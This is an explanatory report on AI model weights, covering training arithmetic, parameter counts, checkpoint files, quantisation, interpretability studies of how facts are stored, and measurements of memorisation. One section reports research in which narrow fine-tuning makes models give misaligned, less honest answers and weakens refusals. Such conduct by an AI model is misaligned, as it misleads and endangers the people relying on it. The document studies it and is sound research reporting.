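# AI model weights: what they store, how they are counted, and why labs guard or release them

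## What weights are and how training produces them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training sets inside a neural network. A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through long chains of multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. Researchers also call them parameters. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of them. Training starts from random values and automatically adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs fit the training data well. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model, a stage engineers call inference.

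Weights are stored in ordinary files. Anyone with the files, suitable code and enough hardware can run the model, so every developer has to decide who gets them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while outsiders can use a closed-weight model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. The experiments in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) used both kinds: Qwen3-8B, which has 8.2 billion parameters, from a public checkpoint, and Gemini 3 Flash through Google's interface. Google does not disclose Gemini 3 Flash's parameter count.

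### A network with three weights

Suppose a very small network has to estimate how many minutes a taxi ride will take. It has two inputs, the distance in kilometres (x₁) and the number of traffic lights (x₂), and one output:

estimate = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂ + b

The three weights are w₁, w₂ and b. (Textbooks often call b a "bias", but training sets it the same way as the others.) They start at 0.5, 1 and 1. The first training example is a ride of 2 kilometres with 3 lights that took 10 minutes.

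The network's prediction is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 1 = 5 minutes, so the error is 5 − 10 = −5. Training works by reducing a single score, which researchers call the loss. A common choice is the square of the error, which here is 25.

The next step is to compute each weight's gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly and the others stayed the same. For this network, calculus gives the gradient as twice the error times the input that the weight multiplies. For w₁ that is 2 × (−5) × 2 = −20. The weight b has no input, so the calculation uses 1 instead. All three gradients are negative, so raising any of the weights slightly would lower the loss.

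The update then moves each weight against its gradient by a small fraction, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, the step looks like this:

| Weight | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.5 | −20 | 0.7 |
| w₂ | 1.0 | −30 | 1.3 |
| b | 1.0 | −10 | 1.1 |

For the same ride, the network now gives 0.7 × 2 + 1.3 × 3 + 1.1 = 6.4 minutes, and the loss has dropped from 25 to about 13. Each further step on this ride removes 28% of the remaining error. After ten steps in total, the estimate is 9.8 minutes.

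One ride isn't enough to determine the weights, because endless combinations of three numbers give 10 minutes for it. Suppose a second ride, after the first update, covers 4 kilometres with no lights and takes 9 minutes. The network estimates 3.9, an error of −5.1. The gradient for w₂ is zero because its input was zero, so w₂ stays at 1.3 while w₁ rises to about 1.11. Over thousands of rides these adjustments balance out, and w₁ ends up near the real number of minutes per kilometre. In large networks, a single weight rarely has such a clear meaning.

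### From three weights to eight billion

A language model goes through the same cycle with text. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public research institutions, is a convenient example because its developers published almost everything about it. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with about 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. This version turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers, then passes the lists through 32 layers, or stages of processing. Each of these layers has an attention part, in which each token's list draws on the lists of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each list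 separately.

Nearly all the weights in these parts belong to weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of weights. Multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix means doing the taxi sum many times, with a different set of weights for each number in the result. (Apertus's developers removed the b terms from its sums.) The feed-forward part applies a simple curved function between its two matrices. Without that function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

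The dimensions that Hernández-Cano and colleagues give are enough to account for the 8 billion:

| Part of the model | Weight matrices | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table (turns tokens into lists) | one, 131,072 × 4,096 | 0.537 billion |
| Attention parts | four in each of 32 layers | 1.342 billion |
| Feed-forward parts | two in each of 32 layers, 4,096 × 21,504 | 5.637 billion |
| Output matrix (turns the last list into a score per token) | one, 131,072 × 4,096 | 0.537 billion |
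| Total | | 8.053 billion |

Developers choose these sizes and can change them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, matrix by matrix. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens with 768 numbers each, which makes a table of under 39 million weights. The table in Qwen3.8-27B has 1.27 billion. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) replaced that model's vocabulary with one of only 384 entries, mostly single bytes, which shrank the table to about 2 million weights. The model then needed further training to work with the new vocabulary.

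The loss also differs from the taxi example. For each position in a training text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log P_θ(xᵢ | all tokens before xᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together and N for the number of tokens. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would score 0. Guessing evenly among 131,072 tokens scores 11.8. In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter version, the Apertus team reached 1.843, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 16% for the right token. (The team leaves about 2% of tokens out of the sum, to discourage the model from storing passages word for word.)

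Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the layers, applying the chain rule from calculus at each, until every weight has its own gradient value. The weights are then updated as before, although modern methods also use running averages of past gradients. For the 8-billion-weight model, each step covered 4.2 million tokens early in training and 8.4 million later. Training took about 2.6 million steps and 15 trillion tokens. Later stages change the same weights, using other data and losses, to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

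### Weights as files

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. The Apertus team saved one every 250 steps, which limited the work lost when hardware failed, as it did every few hours. Each save took a few seconds. Checkpoints also let researchers study how a model developed during training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open-weight model from the institute Allen AI, the earliest trained on 1 billion tokens and the latest on about 4 trillion.

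Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* documents a widely used format for storing checkpoints on disk. The first 8 bytes give the length of a header, which lists each tensor (a general word for a list or grid of numbers) with its name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is the raw numbers, one after another. Files in an older format called pickle could run hidden code on the computer of anyone who opened them. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that a safetensors file contains only numerical data and nothing to execute.

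The size of such a file is easy to work out, because the header is tiny by comparison:

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Eight billion parameters at 16 bits each take 16 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A model with 70 billion takes 140 GB.

Quantisation shrinks the file by storing each weight with fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. At 4 bits the 8-billion-weight model needs only 4 GB, but each weight can take only 16 values. A simple scheme takes a block of neighbouring weights, picks a step size for the block, and stores each weight as the nearest whole number of steps. If the step is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is stored as the code 2, which the computer later reads back as 0.2. The step sizes also take up space. If every 32 weights share one 16-bit step size, the total rises to 4.5 bits per weight and the file to 4.5 GB. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head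 Quantization* (2026) likewise cautions that its fourfold saving covers only the raw codes.

Files of this size cost little to store, so a company can easily keep a model's weights after withdrawing the model. Keeping the model available would also require hardware to run it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, a November 2025 policy, commits the company to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The policy also covers models used significantly within the company from then on. Retiring a model therefore doesn't mean deleting it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but continued to offer it to paying users, as Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes.

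### What is not in the weights

People often use "the model" to mean the weights, and sometimes to mean the whole product. One way to separate the two is to imagine copying the checkpoint files to another computer and checking what was copied.

A weights file contains only part of the architecture, which is the plan of which matrices exist and how the computation uses them. For example, the file's header shows that a 4,096 by 21,504 matrix exists, but may not show which nonlinear function follows it. A separate program carries out the computation, and the weights can't be used without it.

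The weights file doesn't include the training data either. At roughly four bytes per token, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus would fill about 60,000 GB, several thousand times the size of the 8-billion model's file. How much of that text the weights nevertheless retain is a separate question. The Apertus team released the weights, the code and the means to rebuild the data as separate items. Most developers release less. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that companies often describe a release as open when they have shared the weights but withheld other key components.

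Algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to build and train a model, are harder to define. The Apertus team matched the final loss of a well-tuned standard design with 30–40% fewer tokens by combining a new activation function, a new method of updating the weights and several smaller changes. Someone could run the model from its finished weights without learning how the team made that saving, but would still have to pay for a training run if they had only the method.

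A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before each conversation. It changes the model's input but not its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a test report on the company's June 2026 models, reports that testers found replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. Anthropic largely dealt with this by rewriting its chatbot's system prompt, and left changes to training for future releases. The "thinking" mode of the newer Apertus models also leaves the weights unchanged, because it is a switch in the template that wraps the user's message. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that turning it on raises the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points.

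Only some of a developer's safeguards against misuse are stored in the weights. If training has taught a model to refuse certain requests, that tendency is in the weights, and anyone who obtains them gets it too. Filters that screen messages and staff who watch accounts for abuse stay with the developer.

### Hard cases

Quantising a model rounds nearly all of its weights, and nobody can recover the lost digits from the result. The quantised model still runs and behaves much like the original, so it counts as a copy for most purposes, including theft. Sometimes the official release is itself quantised. For example, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B with 8-bit weights.

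Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights and changes them. Llama-3.1-Swallow, one of the models in *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026), is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B after more training on Japanese text. Most of its abilities still come from the original weights. No calculation determines how much further training turns one model into a different one. A company might fine-tune on a few thousand examples, while Xu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model on about 4 trillion more tokens and gave the result a new version number.

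Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. The new model has its own weights, perhaps in matrices of different shapes, and none are copied from the original. Abilities can spread this way even if the original weights never leave the developer's servers.

An encrypted checkpoint is about as large as the original, but its holder cannot read the weights without the key. Someone who steals only the encrypted file therefore does not have the weights in any useful sense unless they later obtain the key.

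Two products can share one set of weights. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes them as "the same underlying model", and the system card states that Fable 5 "has the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5". The difference between them is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

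The classifiers still have a large effect on test results. On cybersecurity tests of skills such as writing working exploits, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 was giving the answers. Anthropic also planned a variant for biologists, with the biology classifiers off and the cybersecurity classifiers on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, again describes a single underlying model. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, a thief who copied those of Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5, with any refusals it learned in training but without the classifiers.

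## How knowledge and behaviour are stored in weights

A language model produces both facts and trained refusals through arithmetic on billions of weights, not by looking up labelled entries in its weights file. When it completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", no single weight stands for Warsaw. In the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, each output of a layer's first feed-forward matrix is the sum of 4,096 products, each using a different weight. The same weights are used for every other token the model processes. Quantised models still work well, which is indirect evidence that the exact value of any one weight matters little.

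### From Poland to Warsaw

Researchers call the list of numbers that represents a token a vector. Each layer changes the vector by adding to it:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

When the model reaches the end of "The capital of Poland is", two of the four attention matrices are used to score how much each earlier token should count. The other two select what to take from the high-scoring tokens and turn it into an update. In the feed-forward part, the first matrix then compares the vector with thousands of learned patterns, the curved function suppresses weak matches, and the second matrix adds a learned update for each pattern that matched.

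In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) followed this process in GPT-2 Medium. Their prompt gave France and Paris as an example and then asked for the capital of Poland. At each layer, they multiplied the unfinished vector by the model's output matrix, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. At layer 18, the top token was "Poland". The feed-forward update in layer 19 changed the top token to "Warsaw".

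They then inserted that update into unrelated text. When the input was the nonsense phrase "table mug free China", repeated, the update made "Beijing" the top prediction. Across a set of countries, the correct capital rose on average from about 10th place to 3rd and came first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases the update had no real effect, and in one error the model gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia. The update seems to be a general step from a country to its capital rather than something specific to Warsaw. If so, part of the fact lies in how the vectors for countries and cities are related.

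*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) found a different division of labour in two GPT models, using sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early feed-forward layers added many related attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. Attention then carried the relation ("is owned by") to the final position, and in about 70% of predictions, attention in the upper layers extracted the answer. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the right answer's probability by up to 60%. If recall works this way, the vector for "Poland" would already contain Warsaw along with many other attributes, and attention would select it. The two studies used different prompts, and a model may well use both mechanisms.

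### Facts as entries in a memory

Much of this work builds on Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They wrote the feed-forward part as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the token's vector and f the curved function. Each row of K is a "key" that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of V is a "value" that makes certain next tokens more likely. To test this, they took a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer, sampled 160 keys, and had graduate students examine the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. In lower layers the fragments often shared a last word, while in upper layers they shared a topic, such as television shows.

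The same study also gives reason not to expect one memory per fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find particular facts and rewrite them. To locate the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, they ran a prompt about it normally, then again with random noise added to the subject, which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". They then restored one internal vector at a time to its value from the normal run and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Over 1,000 facts in a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the subject's last token,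 recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from feed-forward updates in the middle layers.

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one feed-forward matrix W:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here k is the key that the subject produces, and v is a value chosen to make the model state the new fact. The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces and helps the edit disturb other associations as little as possible. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. The added term is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column of numbers and one row. The row determines which vectors trigger the change, and the column determines what it adds. Editing this one fact alters practically every weight in the matrix.

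On a test set of false statements, ROME made the new answer more likely than the true one in essentially all cases, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. It left most neighbouring facts unchanged. Meng and colleagues took these results as evidence that they had found where and how facts are stored.

Later work undermined that conclusion. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, repeated the tracing and editing for 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Edits worked in nearly every layer they tried, including layers where tracing had found little. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. A successful edit therefore shows that editing a matrix can override a fact, but not that the fact was stored there.

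Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, asked whether the edits changed facts at all. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but the edited model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Meng and colleagues had themselves warned that edits work in one direction only. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". With the tools that others had used to locate facts, Niu and colleagues could also trace grammatical number to two neurons in another model, BERT. They concluded that feed-forward weights store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as knowledge, but the failed reversals are hard to reconcile with the idea that a fact is stored as a single editable record.

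In one comparison in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), ROME's success rate also fell from about 96% under the usual evaluation to 59% under more realistic testing. Different model families may also store facts in different places. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers to recall at the subject's last token. The key-value description has not held up as a map of where each fact is stored, but it survives as an account of how the matrices operate, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defends its usefulness.

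### More features than dimensions

One reason for the difficulty is that models appear to represent more properties than their vectors have dimensions. Researchers call such a property, for example "this token refers to Poland", a feature and usually picture it as a direction in the vector space. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a small network can nevertheless store five features in two dimensions by arranging them as a pentagon. They call this superposition.

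Suppose a network stores five countries in two dimensions, with their directions spaced 72 degrees apart. It represents one country by that country's direction, and two countries by the sum of their directions. To read a country back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector and that country's direction, subtracts 0.31 and replaces any negative result with zero.

| Feature | Direction | Result when only Poland is present | Result when Poland and France are present |
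|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.69 | 0 |
| China | (0.31, 0.95) | 0 | 0.31 |
| France | (−0.81, 0.59) | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | (−0.81, −0.59) | 0 | 0 |
| Peru | (0.31, −0.95) | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works when Poland is the only country present. Overlap between the directions gives China and Peru readings of 0.31 each, and the subtraction removes this interference. When Poland and France are both present, the stored vector is (0.19, 0.59), which points towards China, so the network outputs China and neither of the countries that were present.

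Superposition therefore helps only when features seldom occur together. In the experiment by Elhage and colleagues, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features and also distinguishes a phase in which the network drops some features from one in which it keeps them all.

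The number of directions that can be at nearly right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But storing several items in the same dimensions makes weights harder to interpret, because a weight in the next layer that multiplies the vector's first number responds to all five countries. Elhage and colleagues used tiny networks and artificial data, and they said it was very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks.

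### Taking the weights apart

If single weights and single neurons mix many features, researchers need other units. One approach, which works on the vectors, trains simple substitute functions called transcoders to imitate the layers. Researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output on one particular input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) credits such methods with significant advances, but objects that the substitutes have a different mathematical form from the original network, which makes it hard to connect the explanation to the network's weights.

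Their alternative splits the weight matrices themselves into rank-one parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another. The parts, together with a small remainder, must add up to the original matrices, and as few as possible should matter for any given token. Removing any combination of the unneeded parts must also leave the output unchanged. During training, an adversarial search looks for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

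Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million lie outside the embedding table. They found about 10,000 parts in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. Many had a recognisable role. One responded to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". The team also drew attribution graphs between the parts, including one for how the model closes brackets, and edited the weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions.

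The decomposition is far from complete, however. The original model's loss was 2.71. With only the parts marked as needed, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original had reached after 8–12% of its training. A longer adversarial search also found removals that wrecked the output.

Other groups have extended the approach. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. Removing one pair of these components largely suppressed an attention pattern that earlier research had identified. However, the method doesn't separate every mechanism finely. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) saves computation by recovering only the parts that the model uses to process a chosen set of texts.

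A coarser method already works on OLMo-2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted parts of its weight matrices by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. They averaged the curvature over about 20 million tokens. The average is high for directions that matter for many kinds of text and low for a direction that matters for only one memorised passage, even though the loss may bend sharply for that passage.

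The researchers then removed the low-curvature directions from two feed-forward matrices in each of three layers, keeping 60% of the total curvature. Exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations it fell to 16.1%, while a competing method that needs examples of what to remove left it at 60%. General text prediction became somewhat worse. The effect on other abilities varied widely:

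| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy changed little on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on companies' chief executives.

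Arithmetic fell on the side of memory in the study, so the results don't show a clean separation between memory and reasoning. The model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use, and the results are consistent with both. The edit probably doesn't erase the passages permanently, since the researchers expect memorised text to resurface after further training.

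### Dispositions are in the weights too

Fine-tuning can change how a model tends to behave as well as what it can recall. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues showed this effect with training data such as insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. These changes go beyond the familiar finding that fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

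The change to the weights can be remarkably simple. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes the original matrix W and trains only a small addition to it:

W_new = W + B · A

If W has 4,096 rows and 21,504 columns, as a feed-forward matrix in Apertus might, it contains 88 million weights. At rank one, B is one column of 4,096 numbers and A is one row of 21,504, so training sets only 25,600 numbers, or 0.03% as many. The product of B and A still changes nearly every weight in the matrix, as a ROME edit does. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that earlier studies produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one addition.

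A change this small more plausibly strengthens something the original weights already support than adds a whole new character, and two studies from 2026 suggest this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in the model's vectors that accompany the bad behaviour. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the identified directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers. However, applying the same removal to the weights' gradients had no effect, so identifying the directions did not show which weight changes to block.

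Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varies from question to question. They used the model's internal vectors from before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which answers would get worse. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such wide effects, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* argues that the explanations can't be tested against each other because the experiments differ too much.

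### How much researchers can read

The 72 matrices of GPT-2 small contain about 85 million weights. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model is nearly a hundred times larger, and it is small by current standards. Even in the 67-million-parameter model, where researchers could label thousands of parts, those parts only roughly reproduce the whole network's behaviour. In larger models, researchers can sort weights in bulk, find directions linked to a behaviour and test them by intervention, but they can't list the facts and dispositions stored in a checkpoint.

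Some interpretability researchers have lowered their aims accordingly. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his team moved towards methods that it can test on measurable tasks in today's models. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page of its interpretability research, says of these models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Developers still have to run a model and test it to find out what its weights can do.

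## How much weights store, and whether they contain copies of the training data

Researchers can measure how much a checkpoint stores by training a model on data whose information content they know exactly, then calculating how much of that information, in bits, the model has learned. A fact with 1,024 equally likely values carries 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right value.

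### Two bits of knowledge per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, mostly chosen at random from fixed lists, such as 300 universities and 263 employers. One person's details contain about 47.6 bits of information. For 10 million people with names drawn from 160 million possibilities, each name adds about 4 bits, so the whole collection contains about 516 million bits.

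The models followed the GPT-2 design and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. During training, each fact appeared 1,000 times, usually in different words. To measure how much a model had learned, Allen-Zhu and Li added up its loss on the names and values, ignoring the connecting phrases. For example, a model that gave one person's correct details a combined probability of one in eight lacked 3 of the 47.6 bits. Peak capacity was consistently at least 2 bits per parameter, whatever the model's depth or width, and no model exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the 10 million biographies takes roughly 260 million parameters.

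The figure depends on the conditions:

| Condition | Peak bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Each fact appears 1,000 times | 2 |
| Each fact appears 100 times | 1 |
| 1,000 times, then quantised to 8 bits | 2 |
| 1,000 times, then quantised to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| 1,000 times, no feed-forward parts | about 2 |

The last row complicates the idea that facts are stored in feed-forward layers, since attention matrices alone held just as much after long training. When each fact appeared only 100 times, though, removing the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by more than a third. Junk text also reduced capacity: when it made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful texts, as a web address might mark a Wikipedia page, reduced the drop to a factor of two.

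After fine-tuning on questions and answers, the models could say when someone was born, although the training text had stated it in many different ways, so this information was not stored word for word.

### 3.6 bits per parameter

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation by training models on strings of random tokens. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. Nothing in one string helps to predict another, so a model can only do better than chance by memorising. If a trained model gives a string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, someone who has the model can encode that string in 100 bits, because the weights supply the other 604.

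Morris and colleagues added up these savings over datasets of increasing size. The total rose, then levelled off at a maximum that depended on the model's size. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the maximum was about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings. Models stored at 16 bits per weight averaged about 3.5 bits per parameter, and the study's headline estimate is 3.6. Using 32 bits per weight raised the average only to 3.8, so most of the extra bits stored nothing. The 2026 conference version has a slightly different title, *How much can language models memorize?*, which fits the result better because the experiment measures a maximum.

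Neither study shows why 3.6 is higher than 2, but differences between the tasks could explain it. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn English phrasing, which the researchers didn't count, and to connect each fact to a name across many wordings. Morris and colleagues counted every bit of strings that never varied, and they trained for longer on most of them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. Capacity grows in proportion to parameter count in all these experiments, but the number of bits per parameter seems to depend on the task and the training as much as on the model.

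### Memorisation, generalisation and full capacity

With real text, a model can predict a sentence well without having memorised it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰, which a model might produce because it can multiply. They separate the two cases with a reference model, which stands for what anyone could learn about text in general. It is usually a larger model trained on much more data. For a text x,

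memorised bits = log₂ max(p_model(x), p_ref(x)) − log₂ p_ref(x)

If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁹⁰, the trained model has memorised 60 bits of it. If the trained model does no better than the reference, it has memorised zero bits, and any ability to predict the passage counts as generalisation. The reference model may itself have memorised a famous passage, in which case the formula would wrongly classify the passage as general knowledge.

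The researchers then trained models on passages of web text, after removing duplicates. Models memorised datasets small enough to fit within their capacity. As the size of the dataset approached a model's capacity, its predictions on new text got worse. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, those predictions improved quickly and the model memorised less of each passage. This may be because a model without room to store each passage separately has to store what the passages have in common. Models trained on the largest datasets completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never processed.

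The same figures allow a rough estimate for a model of ordinary size:

8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 GB

The 60 TB of text in Apertus's 15 trillion training tokens is nearly 17,000 times what the weights could hold. But text is highly compressible. At the loss of 1.843 from the Apertus trial, each token carries only about 2.7 bits that the model couldn't predict, so 15 trillion tokens would compress to 5 TB. Morris and colleagues put the same number of tokens at 7 TB. The weights could hold less than a thousandth of even the compressed text.

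The estimate extrapolates a long way, because the study measured capacity in models of at most 20 million parameters, 400 times smaller than the one in the example. Its largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, but the study used it only to test predictions about whether an outsider could tell which texts were in the training data. Still, the gap between gigabytes and terabytes is so wide that the model in the example couldn't contain all its training data even if the constant were far off.

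### Books that models know by heart

A model's weights can contain particular works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used for training. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This standard is demanding because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

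For Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 passed. But the model had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of the first Harry Potter book. The table compares Harry Potter with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta over its use of books. It shows how much of each book is in passages with at least the stated probability.

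| Model | Harry Potter, 1% or more | Harry Potter, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, adding only chapter headings. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book.

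These results are consistent with the small average. If a model has memorised six books out of a thousand and nothing of the rest, the average is 0.6%. A book also needs little space. The first Harry Potter book has about 77,000 words, or roughly 0.4 MB of plain text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold 31.5 GB, so the book would take up about 0.001% of that even without compression.

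Repetition probably explains much of why models memorise some works more than others. Training reduces the total loss over all tokens, so learning a passage that occurs a thousand times reduces it about a thousand times as much as learning one that occurs once. Famous books circulate in many copies and are often quoted. The seven largest models in the study had all memorised the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain lines that are widely repeated online. But models of similar size from different developers memorised very different amounts of the same book, and newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones, so how developers prepare and repeat their data evidently matters too.

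### When a match is evidence

A model may also produce a training text by chance or because the prompt makes it predictable, so Morris and colleagues argue that generating a text doesn't prove that the model memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, answer that it does if the model is much more likely to generate the text than comparable text from outside the training data. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of the earlier passages, but the test's false-positive rate was 1.8%. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match of that length is much better evidence of memorisation.

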